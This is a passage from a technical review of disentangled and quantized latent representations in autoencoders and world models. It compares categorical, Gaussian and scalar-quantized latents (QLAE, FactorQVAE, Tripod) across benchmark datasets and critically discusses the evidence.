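Schmidt and colleagues measured both scores on 71 simulated chaotic systems that had no actions. A fixed nonlinear network turned each system's state into 50 observed numbers. They varied the amount of random noise disturbing the state at each step. As the noise rose from zero to its highest level, the median iLat rose from about 0.8 to 0.98 for a neural-network dynamics model, and from about 0.7 to 0.97 for SINDy, which models the rate of change as a sparse combination of polynomial terms. At high noise, the median iDyn over 50 steps was close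 to 1. Noise helps because it moves the state in every direction, so the data show how the latents should respond to each kind of change.

Models can agree with each other without fully recovering the factors. At the highest noise level, independently trained versions of a baseline that predicted no change agreed almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.99 after affine alignment), yet the baseline's median iLat was only about 0.8.

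SINDy can also give readable equations, and Schmidt and colleagues show one set next to the true equations. For this comparison, they fitted an affine map from the latents to the true state, rewrote the equations in the true coordinates and removed small coefficients. This alignment requires the true state, which a researcher studying an unknown system would not have.

### Comparison with DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM

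The main control experiments used pixels from three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, and CartPole. Consistency is the $R^2$ between models trained with different seeds after the best affine alignment. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduced latent rollout consistency (LRC), the $R^2$ between the predicted latent state and the encoder's later output, here one second ahead. Equivariance accuracy (EQA) is how often the prediction is closer to the correct future observation than to any of 512 alternatives. These three scores are percentages averaged over the tasks, and the maximum reward is 1,000.

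| Model | Consistency | LRC | EQA | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 43.4 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 87.5 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 99.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec-sigreg | 96.9 | 96.1 | 67.9 | 434 | 570 | 221 |
| world2vec-dcl | 95.5 | 97.7 | 70.7 | 826 | 895 | 232 |

World2vec's predictions are much more consistent than those of the other models, and it has about 300,000 parameters against their 5 to 18 million. But the test somewhat favours world2vec. The test episodes came from random actions, as did world2vec's training data, whereas DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained on data they gathered while learning the task. Schmidt and colleagues also used EQA to choose world2vec's settings. The comparison provides little evidence about DreamerV3's categorical latents, since the models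 also differ in their losses, data and size.

LeWM's zero should also be read with caution, because the LeWM in the table was trained on a different dataset from world2vec for the reaching task. A version trained on the same 25-frames-per-second dataset as world2vec had an LRC of 95.2 per cent on that task, which would raise LeWM's average to about 32. However, its reward was only 21. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the planner led it into states that were rare in random play, where its predictions were poor.

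No model in the table has a reported iLat score on these pixel tasks. Schmidt and colleagues do not expect linear recovery there because the simulations have no noise, but they did train nonlinear probes on world2vec. Their results show that a model can become much better at predicting its own latents without recovering more of the environment. When they trained world2vec-sigreg on 20-step instead of one-step predictions, its LRC on CartPole rose from 0 to 86.4 per cent, but the probe's $R^2$ for the true state barely changed, from 38.4 to 38.3 per cent.

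World2vec did not solve CartPole from pixels. When its input was instead an invertible nonlinear mixture of the cart's position and the pole's angle, it reached rewards of about 850 with one mixing layer and 700 with five. The dynamics were the same, so the difficulty with pixels is probably in extracting the state from images.

### When the assumptions fail

Many actions change several factors at once. Suppose the gridworld showed the key while the agent carried it, and the state listed the key's column as a separate factor. Each step while carrying the key would then move the agent and the key by the same amount. Steps before the pickup move only the agent, so they can still separate the two columns. If the agent already held the key at the start of every recording, the data would contain no such steps, and CITRIS could not separate the columns even with perfect labels.

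A hidden factor can make other factors change together. Suppose the lamp and an electronic lock share a power supply that never appears in the images. A power cut would turn off the lamp and release the lock in the same step, and the earlier images would not explain why. BISCUIT's theorem assumes there are no hidden causes of this kind. CITRIS allows a hidden cause to influence which factors the interventions target, but still requires independent noise in the factors themselves.

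When factors affect each other within one time step, this also violates both sets of assumptions. *Causal Machine Learning* notes that CITRIS fails to find the right causal graph in this case. The successor to CITRIS, iCITRIS, allows such effects, but it needs interventions that cut a factor off entirely from its usual causes, so a push that only makes a door more likely to open would not qualify.

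The theorems require observations that determine the state, and a single frame usually doesn't show how fast things are moving. World2vec therefore uses three frames, which is enough to estimate a velocity but not to locate a key that disappeared behind a wall a hundred frames ago. Even velocities are hard to recover in practice. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained probes on DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, the errors for positions were mostly 0 to 7 per cent of the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels, against 3 to 22 per cent for velocities. Models given the true state instead of pixels consistently did better on velocities.

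In theory, image noise is less of a problem for CITRIS because the remainder group can absorb it, provided the image determines both the noise and the factors. However, *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025) reports that CITRIS-VAE failed to recover the factors of a simple physical system from real data. It also failed with synthetic images and measurements, so flaws in the real recordings cannot fully explain the result, and the cause remains unknown. The guarantees apply to models that fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training may fall well short of that.

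## Categorical against Gaussian autoencoders: the rotation argument

The form of the latents could favour separate factors even without information about time or actions. The DreamerV2 team found that categorical latents worked better than Gaussian ones in this predecessor of DreamerV3, but did not know why. In *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations*, Friede, Reimers and colleagues (2023) investigated why by comparing the two kinds of latent in autoencoders for still images. They argue that a VAE can often rotate its Gaussian latents without raising its training loss, which mixes the factors, and that a grid of ordered categories makes such rotations harder.

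### When rotation costs nothing

Suppose a VAE stores a disc's horizontal and vertical position in two latents, $x$ and $y$. Another VAE could store the same position in coordinates turned by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{x + y}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{y - x}{\sqrt2}.$$

After the rotation, moving the disc sideways changes both latents. The reconstruction is equally good because the decoder can undo the rotation, as it can undo the mixing of coordinates in the impossibility theorem.

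The KL term doesn't penalise this if the encoder adds equally strong noise to both latents. Equal noise forms a round cloud around the encoder's mean, and rotating a round cloud leaves its shape unchanged. For a rotation matrix $R$ and covariance $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$,

$$R\,\Sigma R^\top = \sigma^2 R R^\top = \sigma^2 I = \Sigma.$$

The means enter the KL term only through the sum of their squares. A disc at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ has a sum of 1, and so does its rotated version at $u = 0.71$, $v = -0.71$. Friede and colleagues expect equal noise in the two latents when two factors affect the image about equally, as horizontal and vertical position do. They also expect it when confusing two images is penalized so heavily that the noise in both latents shrinks to almost nothing.

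If the best noise levels differ between latents, rotation raises the loss. Suppose they are 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size, and that the reconstruction error grows with the square of the noise. The encoder can only set the noise of each latent separately, so after a 45-degree rotation it can no longer give position less noise than size. Its best compromise is a noise level of about 0.14 in both latents, which raises the loss by about 1.4 bits per image.

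Gaussian VAEs often separate factors even though rotating their prior leaves it unchanged. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (Duan, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) draws on earlier theory to argue that VAEs separate factors by how much each one changes the reconstruction. Moving a sprite usually changes more pixels than resizing it, so position and size tend to end up in different latents. Horizontal and vertical position affect the reconstruction by similar amounts, but a β-VAE in *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) still learned a separate Gaussian latent for each.

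### From categories to a grid

In the categorical VAE of Friede and colleagues, the encoder gives each latent $i$ a positive weight $\alpha_i^j$ for each of $m$ categories. Drawing a category at random would block the gradient, so the model uses the Gumbel-softmax, a smooth approximation to a random draw. It adds independent noise $g_i^j$ from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each weight and rescales the results to sum to 1:

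$$y_i^j = g_i^j + \log \alpha_i^j, \qquad z_i^j = \frac{e^{y_i^j}}{\sum_k e^{y_i^k}}.$$

With this kind of noise, category $j$ has the largest entry with probability proportional to $\alpha_i^j$. The sample is only approximately one-hot, but it varies smoothly with the weights, so the encoder receives a gradient.

The model then converts the $m$ entries into one number by placing the categories at equal distances between 0 and 1:

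$$\bar z_i = \sum_{j=1}^m \frac{j-1}{m-1}\, z_i^j.$$

Five categories would lie at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The main experiments used 64 categories and an interval from −1 to 1. The decoder receives only $\bar z_i$.

Friede and colleagues added this ordering themselves, partly because most disentanglement metrics assume ordered latents. In ordinary one-hot latents, such as those in DreamerV3, the categories have no order and are all equally far apart. Two one-hot codes are still closer if they differ in one latent than in two, so part of the argument below might carry over. But the argument relies on neighbouring categories, which one-hot latents don't have.

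The ordering matters because samples are soft early in training. If the encoder divides its weight between the second and third of five categories, $\bar z_i$ always falls between 0.25 and 0.5. If it divides the weight between the first and fifth, $\bar z_i$ can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The KL term is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the order of the categories, but the wider spread makes reconstruction worse. Training therefore favours adjacent categories when the encoder is uncertain, and similar images tend to get nearby values. Later, better reconstruction requires less randomness, so the encoder comes to assign each image one category per latent.

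Two such latents form a square grid, in which a point's nearest neighbours lie along the axes and its diagonal neighbours are $\sqrt2$ times as far away. Friede and colleagues hypothesise that the images most similar to a given one usually differ from it in a single factor, since pixels turn even continuous factors into small steps. If training places the most similar images at neighbouring grid points, moving the disc one step sideways should change one latent. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, the same step would be diagonal and change both latents. The only rotations that map the grid onto itself are quarter turns, which swap or reverse the axes but don't mix them.

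### Weak points in the grid argument

A fine grid barely restricts rotation. With 64 categories, rounding a rotated code to the nearest grid point moves each latent by less than 1 per cent of its range. The disc images had only about 40 distinct horizontal positions, so the grid was finer than the factor it had to represent.

The loss at the end of training doesn't favour the aligned code either. Once the encoder assigns each image exactly one category per latent, the KL divergence from the uniform prior is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits per latent, whichever categories it assigns. A flexible decoder can reconstruct the images from any one-to-one code. Any preference for aligned latents must therefore come from how training proceeds, including the period when samples are soft, or from which functions the networks learn most easily.

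The grid also permits rearrangements other than rotations. For example, the XOR encoding of door and key uses the same four grid points as the true code in a different order. Only the preference for neighbours favours the true code over this one, because picking up the key changes both latents in the XOR encoding.

That preference depends on which images are similar in pixels. In Shapes3D, changing the wall colour alters far more pixels than slightly changing both the object's size and its shape, so an image that differs in two factors can be closer to the original than one that differs in a single factor. The argument works best for factors with similar effects on the image, which are also the ones that Gaussian latents are most likely to mix.

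### Results on discs and on six image datasets

Friede and colleagues tested for rotation directly, using images of a disc whose position varied. They trained 50 Gaussian and 50 categorical VAEs, each with two latents, and plotted where a grid of disc positions landed in the latent space. Even the Gaussian models with the highest MIG, the compactness score, had rotated latent spaces. More than a quarter of the categorical models had latent spaces parallel to the axes, so categorical latents made alignment more common but far from certain.

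The main comparison used six image datasets: dSprites, a coloured version called C-dSprites, SmallNORB, Cars3D, Shapes3D and MPI3D. On each dataset, Friede and colleagues trained 300 Gaussian and 300 categorical VAEs with different random seeds and the same architecture apart from the latents. They scored the models with the six metrics from the 2019 study. The categorical VAE had the better median score in 31 of the 36 combinations of dataset and metric. On MPI3D, its advantage ranged from 2 per cent for Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity to 104 per cent for MIG. Its median MIG was higher on every dataset except SmallNORB, including 336 per cent higher on dSprites.

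These percentages look large partly because the Gaussian VAE scored so low. Its median MIG, calculated from them, was about 4 per cent on dSprites and 6 per cent on MPI3D. The table gives median MIG in per cent for the categorical VAE, the Gaussian FactorVAE and FactorVAE's categorical counterpart, FactorDVAE. The two Factor models also penalise total correlation, which is the dependence between latents. The last row is explained below.

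| | dSprites | C-dSprites | SmallNORB | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical VAE | 17.4 | 9.4 | 19.0 | 8.5 | 28.8 | 12.8 |
| FactorVAE | 17.4 | 14.3 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.7 | 11.1 |
| FactorDVAE | 21.7 | 15.5 | 23.2 | 14.9 | 42.4 | 30.5 |
| Selected without labels | 39.5 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 19.1 | 40.1 | 32.3 |

On five of the six datasets, categorical latents alone did no better than a Gaussian model with the penalty (FactorVAE). Categorical latents with the penalty (FactorDVAE) usually did best, and their largest gain was on MPI3D, where the median score rose from FactorVAE's 11.1 per cent to 30.5 per cent. But the middle half of FactorVAE's runs there ranged from 6.9 to 31.3 per cent, so at least a quarter of them beat FactorDVAE's median. The middle half of FactorDVAE's runs ranged only from 26.0 to 32.1 per cent, so much of its advantage was that it reached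 similar scores more reliably.

This categorical VAE usually separated factors better than an ordinary Gaussian one, but the results don't show that resistance to rotation was the reason. The categorical latents also had a bounded range, a different kind of noise and a limit of 6 bits each. The bounded range may even have made MIG more accurate for the categorical VAE, since a few extreme values can distort the bins used to estimate it for Gaussian latents. A more direct test of the rotation argument would be to check whether the gains are concentrated in pairs of factors with similar effects on the image.

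Categories also make it easy to use some kinds of prior knowledge. In an experiment with 1,000 labelled images, Friede and colleagues built in the number of values each factor could take by switching off the surplus categories. The categorical VAE's median MIG on MPI3D rose from 39.2 to 52.1 per cent, though on Shapes3D it barely changed.

### Choosing models by the straight-through gap

Some categorical models never became fully discrete, and Friede and colleagues observed that these separated factors less well. They therefore proposed the straight-through gap as a selection score that needs no labels. It compares the training objective $\mathcal L$ computed from the soft samples with the same objective after rounding each sample to its largest category:

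$$\mathrm{Gap}_{ST}(x) = \big|\mathcal L^{ST}(x) - \mathcal L(x)\big|.$$

The gap is zero if the samples are already one-hot. A smaller gap was associated with higher MIG, DCI and SAP on most datasets, but Friede and colleagues acknowledge that the correlations were not strong. The last row of the table shows the MIG of the models with the smallest gap. On average it was 22 per cent higher than FactorDVAE's median, but dSprites accounted for about half of that average, and on SmallNORB and Shapes3D these models scored slightly below the median.

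The merged four-valued code for door and key would have a gap of zero, as would the XOR encoding, so the score cannot be used to tell them apart.

Duan and colleagues published an unsupervised selection score for disentanglement, called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking, in 2019, before Friede and colleagues described their straight-through gap as the first such score to their knowledge. Duan and colleagues' method ranks models by agreement between seeds, on the idea that models which separate the factors should resemble each other, while models which mix them should each do so differently. They tested it on 5,400 models and found that it worked about as well as metrics that use labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* later used the same ranking. The straight-through gap needs only one trained model rather than several, but it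 applies only to categorical latents.

### Later work on rotation and discrete latents

The 2023 experiments used still images without actions or a transition model, so they can't show whether categorical latents help a world model separate factors. Rotation has since become a problem for world models too, because the guarantee for LeJEPA leaves a rotation undetermined. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine the rotation without discrete latents.

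The method rotates the latents until the observed variables depend on as few of them as possible. If position affects one set of pixels and colour another, a 45-degree rotation makes each latent affect both sets, so the aligned latents have fewer links to pixels. The theorem requires every factor to affect a different set of observed variables. Raw pixels fail this requirement for a disc that can appear anywhere, because horizontal and vertical movement can change the same pixels.

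Continuous latents can also have a grid. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) considers factors whose probability density jumps at fixed values, whatever the other factors are. For example, if a disc's position is uniform within a square, the density drops to zero at each edge. These jumps form a grid that remains after any smooth, invertible distortion. Realigning the grid with the axes recovers which cell each factor's value falls in, up to the order and direction of the axes. The factors needn't be independent.

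Barin Pacela, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement*, turned this into a training penalty. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes each latent's distribution a triangle without jumps, so rewarding sharp jumps in these distributions favours the unrotated axes. On Shapes3D, adding the penalty to a β-VAE raised DCI $D$ from 0.70 to 0.80. They chose the settings and seeds by $D$, which requires labels. Still, the result suggests that a grid can help without categorical latents.

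*Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (Baykal, Kandemir and Unal, 2024) makes a closer comparison of categorical and Gaussian latents but does not measure rotation. In its categorical model, the dVAE, each latent selects one of 64 learned numbers from a shared list. The paper compares the dVAE with a β-VAE of similar architecture on Shapes3D, MPI3D and Isaac3D, a dataset of rendered robot arms. Each pair in the table gives the β-VAE first and the dVAE second.

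| Dataset | DCI $D$ | InfoM | Squared reconstruction error (×10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.56 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.70 | 1.6 / 4.4 |
| Isaac3D | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.60 | 1.5 / 3.6 |
| MPI3D | 0.36 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.39 | 1.2 / 2.2 |

The categorical model was more modular on the two rendered datasets but not on MPI3D, where Friede and colleagues had found that MIG doubled. The results may differ because Baykal and colleagues tuned the weight of the KL term for each dataset, which may have given them a stronger Gaussian model. The two studies also used different metrics. The dVAE's reconstructions were worse on all three datasets, which Baykal and colleagues attribute to the KL term dominating training.

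Baykal and colleagues also tested vector quantization, which Friede and colleagues had left out. In a related model that favours the codebook entries nearest to the encoder's output, they replaced 64 single numbers with 64 vectors of 16 numbers each. On Shapes3D, the reconstruction error halved, but InfoM fell from 0.69 to 0.47 and DCI $D$ from 0.73 to 0.65. Disentanglement therefore depends on how a latent is quantized as well as on whether it is discrete.

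## Scalar quantization with weight decay: the quantized-latent autoencoder

The quantized-latent autoencoder (QLAE) of Hsu and colleagues rounds each latent to one of ten learned numbers. Its encoder and decoder train under unusually strong weight decay, which steadily pulls the network's weights towards zero. QLAE does not add noise to the latents or penalize dependence between them. Hsu and colleagues reason that because realistic images arise from combinations of a few factors, a latent space built from combinations of a few values should make those factors easier to find.

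### How QLAE encodes an image

Each latent has its own codebook of ten numbers, which start out evenly spaced from −0.5 to 0.5:

$$-0.500,\ -0.389,\ -0.278,\ -0.167,\ -0.056,\ 0.056,\ 0.167,\ 0.278,\ 0.389,\ 0.500.$$

Suppose an encoder with three latents outputs (0.31, −0.12, 0.47) for some image. The first number is 0.032 away from 0.278 and 0.079 away from 0.389, so it becomes 0.278. Likewise, −0.12 becomes −0.167 and 0.47 becomes 0.500. The decoder then reconstructs the image from (0.278, −0.167, 0.500).

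With $z_c$ for the encoder's output and $z$ for the rounded vector, training minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{reconstruct}} + 0.01\,\|\mathrm{StopGradient}(z_c) - z\|^2 + 0.01\,\|z_c - \mathrm{StopGradient}(z)\|^2.$$

The two squared distances are the quantization loss and the commitment loss. In the example both equal about 0.0041 before weighting. The quantization loss moves the codebook entry 0.278 up towards 0.31, while the commitment loss moves the encoder's output down towards 0.278. The VQ-VAE, the standard autoencoder with vector quantization, gives these losses weights of 1 and 0.25. Hsu and colleagues found that training with single numbers as codebook entries stayed stable at much smaller weights, which leaves the encoder freer to rearrange its codes.

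Weight decay changes each step of training for a network weight $w$ to

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta\,u,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of the decay and $u$ the usual update. Hsu and colleagues used $\eta = 0.001$ and tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a weight that receives no other updates shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in 10,000 steps, and training ran for up to 200,000. The codebooks themselves do not decay.

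This design is meant to favour simple functions. A flexible network can reconstruct images from many convoluted codes, and Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest mapping from the grid to the images is close to the true one. For example, a decoder has to combine two latents to draw the door if the code uses the XOR of door and key, but needs only one if door and key have separate latents.

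### Why a vector codebook behaves differently

QLAE uses twelve latents for Shapes3D, which has six factors. Their 120 codebook numbers define $10^{12}$ possible codes, and changing one number changes a tenth of those codes. If every code were a separate vector, changing one vector would affect only the images assigned to it.

The VQ-VAE in the comparison lies between these extremes. It splits the encoder's output into twelve pieces of 64 numbers each and replaces each piece with one of 512 shared vectors. A single piece can therefore represent all 100 combinations of floor colour and object colour, which is more than a ten-valued latent can represent. The decoder can then learn a separate meaning for each combination.

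QLAE limits the capacity of each latent much more than the total capacity. Twelve ten-valued latents can carry about 40 bits, but 19 bits are enough to number all 480,000 images in Shapes3D. Factors with few values can still share a latent. In MPI3D, a dataset that includes photographs of a real robot arm, the three camera heights and three background colours make only nine combinations, so one ten-valued latent can encode both.

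### Results on four image datasets

Hsu and colleagues used Shapes3D, MPI3D, Isaac3D and Falcor3D, which shows one rendered scene under varying lighting and camera positions. The models shared the same architecture apart from the latents, and each had twice as many latents as the dataset had factors. For each method and dataset, they tuned one setting over two random seeds, then trained with five more seeds. The comparison included BioAE, an autoencoder that keeps its latents non-negative and small. The table gives InfoM for each dataset, followed by averages over all four.

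| Model | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | Mean InfoM | Mean InfoE | Mean DCI $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| BioAE | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| VQ-VAE | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
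| QLAE | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 |

QLAE was clearly more modular on average by both InfoM and $D$. On Falcor3D, it led the β-VAE on $D$ by 0.50 to 0.32 but only tied with it on InfoM. The tie depends on a step before scoring, in which latents that hardly vary were removed. With those latents included, the β-VAE's InfoM would have been 0.47. Removing them seems fair, because changing them had no visible effect on the decoded images.

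Linear explicitness improved little on average, and on MPI3D it fell from 0.72 for the plain autoencoder to 0.63 for QLAE. A random forest recovered the factors about equally well from both (0.83 and 0.85), so QLAE's latents still contained the information, but a linear model could recover less of it.

Hsu and colleagues' claim that QLAE achieves modularity without worse reconstruction holds for three datasets but not for Shapes3D, where QLAE's InfoM was highest. Its reconstructions there were 4.4 decibels worse than the plain autoencoder's, or nearly three times the squared error, although Hsu and colleagues kept only autoencoders whose reconstructions they considered nearly perfect.

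They also changed latents by hand and decoded the results. On Isaac3D, each QLAE latent usually changed only one factor, and sometimes two. The effects were less consistent on MPI3D. One latent controlled the camera height in two example images, but a different latent controlled it in a third. Several other latents occasionally moved the robot arm slightly. A label given to a latent after inspecting one image could therefore be wrong for another.

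### The contribution of each design choice

To see which parts of QLAE mattered, Hsu and colleagues removed them one at a time. All scores are averages over the four datasets.

| Model | InfoM | InfoE | DCI $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| QLAE | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| One codebook shared by all latents | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| No weight decay | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| VQ-VAE with weight decay | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
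| VQ-VAE without weight decay | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.28 |

Quantization and weight decay work better together than either does alone. Without weight decay, QLAE's InfoM was only slightly above the β-VAE's 0.59. Hsu and colleagues also tuned weight decay for the plain autoencoder, at strengths up to 0.1, but its InfoM reached only 0.40. Weight decay also accounts for QLAE's poor reconstructions on Shapes3D, since removing it improved them by 4.6 decibels, though InfoM fell from 0.95 to 0.69.

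Using one shared codebook instead of separate ones made no difference to InfoM on Shapes3D, but reduced it from 0.78 to 0.65 on Isaac3D. Hsu and colleagues say that separate codebooks make it easier to optimise each value stably.

When scored on its codebook indices, the VQ-VAE with weight decay comes fairly close to QLAE on InfoM and beats it on Falcor3D, but its $D$ is well below QLAE's.

The paper also tests quantization in an InfoGAN, which generates images from random latents and trains an encoder to recover those latents. Quantization with weight decay raised mean InfoM from 0.50 to 0.63, and quantization alone raised it to 0.61. Quantization therefore helps outside autoencoders too, but the large effect of weight decay may be specific to them.

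Hsu and colleagues say they do not understand why QLAE works as well as it does. A small clue comes from one of their failed variations, in which they turned on weight decay only halfway through training. This was at most marginally better than applying it throughout.

### FactorQVAE: one codebook and a penalty on dependence

Baykal and colleagues object to giving every latent a codebook of the same size. Ten values are too few for a robot position with 40 values and more than an object size with two values needs. Their model, FactorQVAE, lets all latents share one codebook of 64 numbers, so that training can decide which latents use which values. It also picks values at random during training. If $e_k$ is a codebook number and $c_j$ is the encoder's output for latent $j$, the model selects $e_k$ with probability

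$$q(z_j = e_k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-|c_j - e_k|)}{\sum_{k'} \exp(-|c_j - e_{k'}|)},$$

using the Gumbel-softmax to pass gradients through the choice. To this it adds FactorVAE's total correlation penalty.

The penalty helped more than the shared codebook did. Without the penalty, FactorQVAE had an InfoM of 0.69 on Shapes3D and 0.51 on Isaac3D, about the same as QLAE in the same experiments. With it, the scores rose to 0.84 and 0.68. On MPI3D, FactorQVAE had the highest $D$ of any model (0.46), but its InfoM was 0.33, below the Gaussian β-VAE's 0.39 and FactorVAE's 0.40.

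In these experiments, QLAE scored far below its original results. Hsu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) also retrained QLAE in *Tripod*, with new code and a different architecture. The table shows InfoM from all three papers, first for the best Gaussian VAE in each and then for QLAE.

| Dataset | Original, 2023 | *Tripod* | Baykal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.61 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.86 | 0.62 / 0.71 |
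| MPI3D | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.45 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.31 |
| Falcor3D | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.62 | not tested |
| Isaac3D | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.56 / 0.52 |

Baykal and colleagues gave QLAE 16 values per codebook instead of ten, used another architecture and listed no weight decay among its settings. Their score of 0.71 on Shapes3D is close to the 0.69 that the original paper reports without weight decay. Their scores on the other two datasets are lower still, so missing weight decay probably doesn't fully explain the low results. The *Tripod* experiments did tune weight decay, yet QLAE's average lead over the β-TCVAE shrank from 0.18 to 0.06. Scalar quantization still looks helpful there, but the large margin in the 2023 paper seems to depend on details of the set-up.

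### Tripod and the number of permitted values

Tripod combines quantization with two penalties and fixes the permitted values in advance. With $e$ for the encoder's output and $n_q$ for the number of values, each latent is

$$z = \frac{2}{n_q - 1}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{n_q - 1}{2}\big(\tanh(e) + 1\big)\right) - 1.$$

The main experiments used $n_q = 12$, which rounds an encoder output of 0.3 to 0.273. Because the quantization values are fixed, the model needs neither the quantization loss nor the commitment loss.

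One penalty again discourages dependence between latents. Rounded codes are isolated points, so the method places a small Gaussian bump around each code in a batch and estimates total correlation from the resulting smooth distribution. The other penalty discourages one latent from changing the effect of another. For a unit in the decoder with second derivatives $H_{ij}$ with respect to latents $i$ and $j$, it is

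$$\frac{\sum_{i \neq j} (H_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} (H_{ij}\,\sigma_i \sigma_j)^2},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of latent $i$. A unit that computes $z_1^2 + z_2^2$ has a penalty of 0, while one that computes $z_1 z_2$ has a penalty of 1. An earlier version used only the unscaled numerator, which a model could reduce without changing the images. If it doubles every latent and adjusts the decoder to match, every second derivative falls to a quarter of its size.

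On the same four datasets, Tripod had a mean InfoM of 0.78, compared with 0.68 for QLAE and 0.62 for the β-TCVAE. A version that combined the earlier forms of all three ideas did no better than QLAE. Removing the interaction penalty reduced Tripod's InfoM to 0.70, and removing the dependence penalty reduced it to 0.73. The interaction penalty also made each training step take about two and a half times as long.

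Raising the number of permitted values from 12 to 144 caused the largest drop, reducing InfoM to 0.56. This finely quantized model, which had both penalties, was less modular than the continuous β-TCVAE. Hsu and colleagues kept the penalty strengths they had chosen for 12 values, so a retuned model might have done better. But Baykal and colleagues found a similar pattern on Shapes3D. Without the total correlation penalty, InfoM was 0.75 with 32 codebook numbers, 0.69 with 64 and 0.51 with 128, although $D$ hardly changed. Modularity seems to depend more on having few values per latent than on the latents being discrete.

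Finer quantization raised Tripod's linear explicitness from 0.90 to 0.92 on average, and from 0.84 to 0.97 on MPI3D. Choosing the number of values therefore involves a trade-off between separating the factors and making them easy to read.

The best number of values is hard to choose without labels. *Tripod* suggests starting with too few and adding more until reconstruction stops improving. This assumes that the true factors are close to the shortest description of the data. The door and key from the gridworld violate that assumption, because a joint code for them is shorter than two separate ones.

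### Do benchmarks with discrete factors favour discrete codes?

Hsu and colleagues worry that they have fitted QLAE too closely to existing benchmarks. Like the model itself, these benchmarks have discrete factors and nearly noise-free images. The researchers point out that QLAE can represent factors with up to 40 values by spreading each factor over several ten-valued latents, but they still call for benchmarks with continuous factors.

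On InfoM, QLAE only tied with the β-VAE on Falcor3D, where every factor has five or six values, but it led by 0.16 on MPI3D, where the robot's horizontal and vertical positions have 40 values each. If QLAE succeeded mainly because each factor fits into one codebook, its advantage should have been greatest on Falcor3D. These results count somewhat against the simplest form of the objection, though the datasets differ in many other ways.

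A more serious concern is that all four datasets contain every combination of factor values exactly once. The factors therefore form a complete grid, which a grid of latents can reproduce exactly. An agent's frames, by contrast, never show an open door without a key, and a single ten-valued latent could store the three combinations that occur. Tripod and FactorQVAE would even encourage this, because they penalise dependence between latents.

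Continuous factors pose a different problem, because a small change in the factor can cause a large change in the latents. Suppose two ten-valued latents store the first and second decimal digits of an object's position. Moving from 0.19 to 0.20 changes the first latent from 1 to 2 and the second from 9 to 0, its highest value to its lowest. InfoM can still be perfect because both latents carry only the position, but a transition model would have to learn these jumps, and editing one digit would not move the object smoothly.

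Baykal and colleagues suggest that all the models struggle with MPI3D because the factors in real environments depend on one another, and some are discrete while others are continuous. They propose combining discrete and continuous latents. But MPI3D also contains every combination of factors equally often, so dependence between the factors can't explain the scores. The factors may still interact in how they affect the image, for instance when the arm hides part of the object.

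There seems to be no direct test of QLAE on continuous or correlated factors, and work from 2025 and 2026 offers only indirect evidence. Barin Pacela and colleagues contrast quantization into fixed bins with their own penalty, which rewards sharp jumps in each latent's distribution. Their method looks for boundaries already present in continuous factors and allows them to be correlated, whereas Tripod assumes they are independent. The penalty's success on Shapes3D supports a grid-like latent space, but not rounding to preset values.

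The correlated versions of Shapes3D in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* would suit a test of QLAE, but that paper's results do not concern quantized latents. *Disentanglement with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2026) reports that its latent state withstands noise better than those of earlier methods, but robustness to noise is a separate issue from whether the factors are continuous or correlated.

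Such a test would also be hard to score, because metrics can fail to distinguish dependence between factors from mixing in the latents. Joshi and colleagues found this problem with both five and ten factors. QLAE's InfoM on correlated data would therefore need to be compared with the InfoM of the true factors.

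## Discrete latents in reinforcement-learning world models: Atari, gridworlds and continuous control

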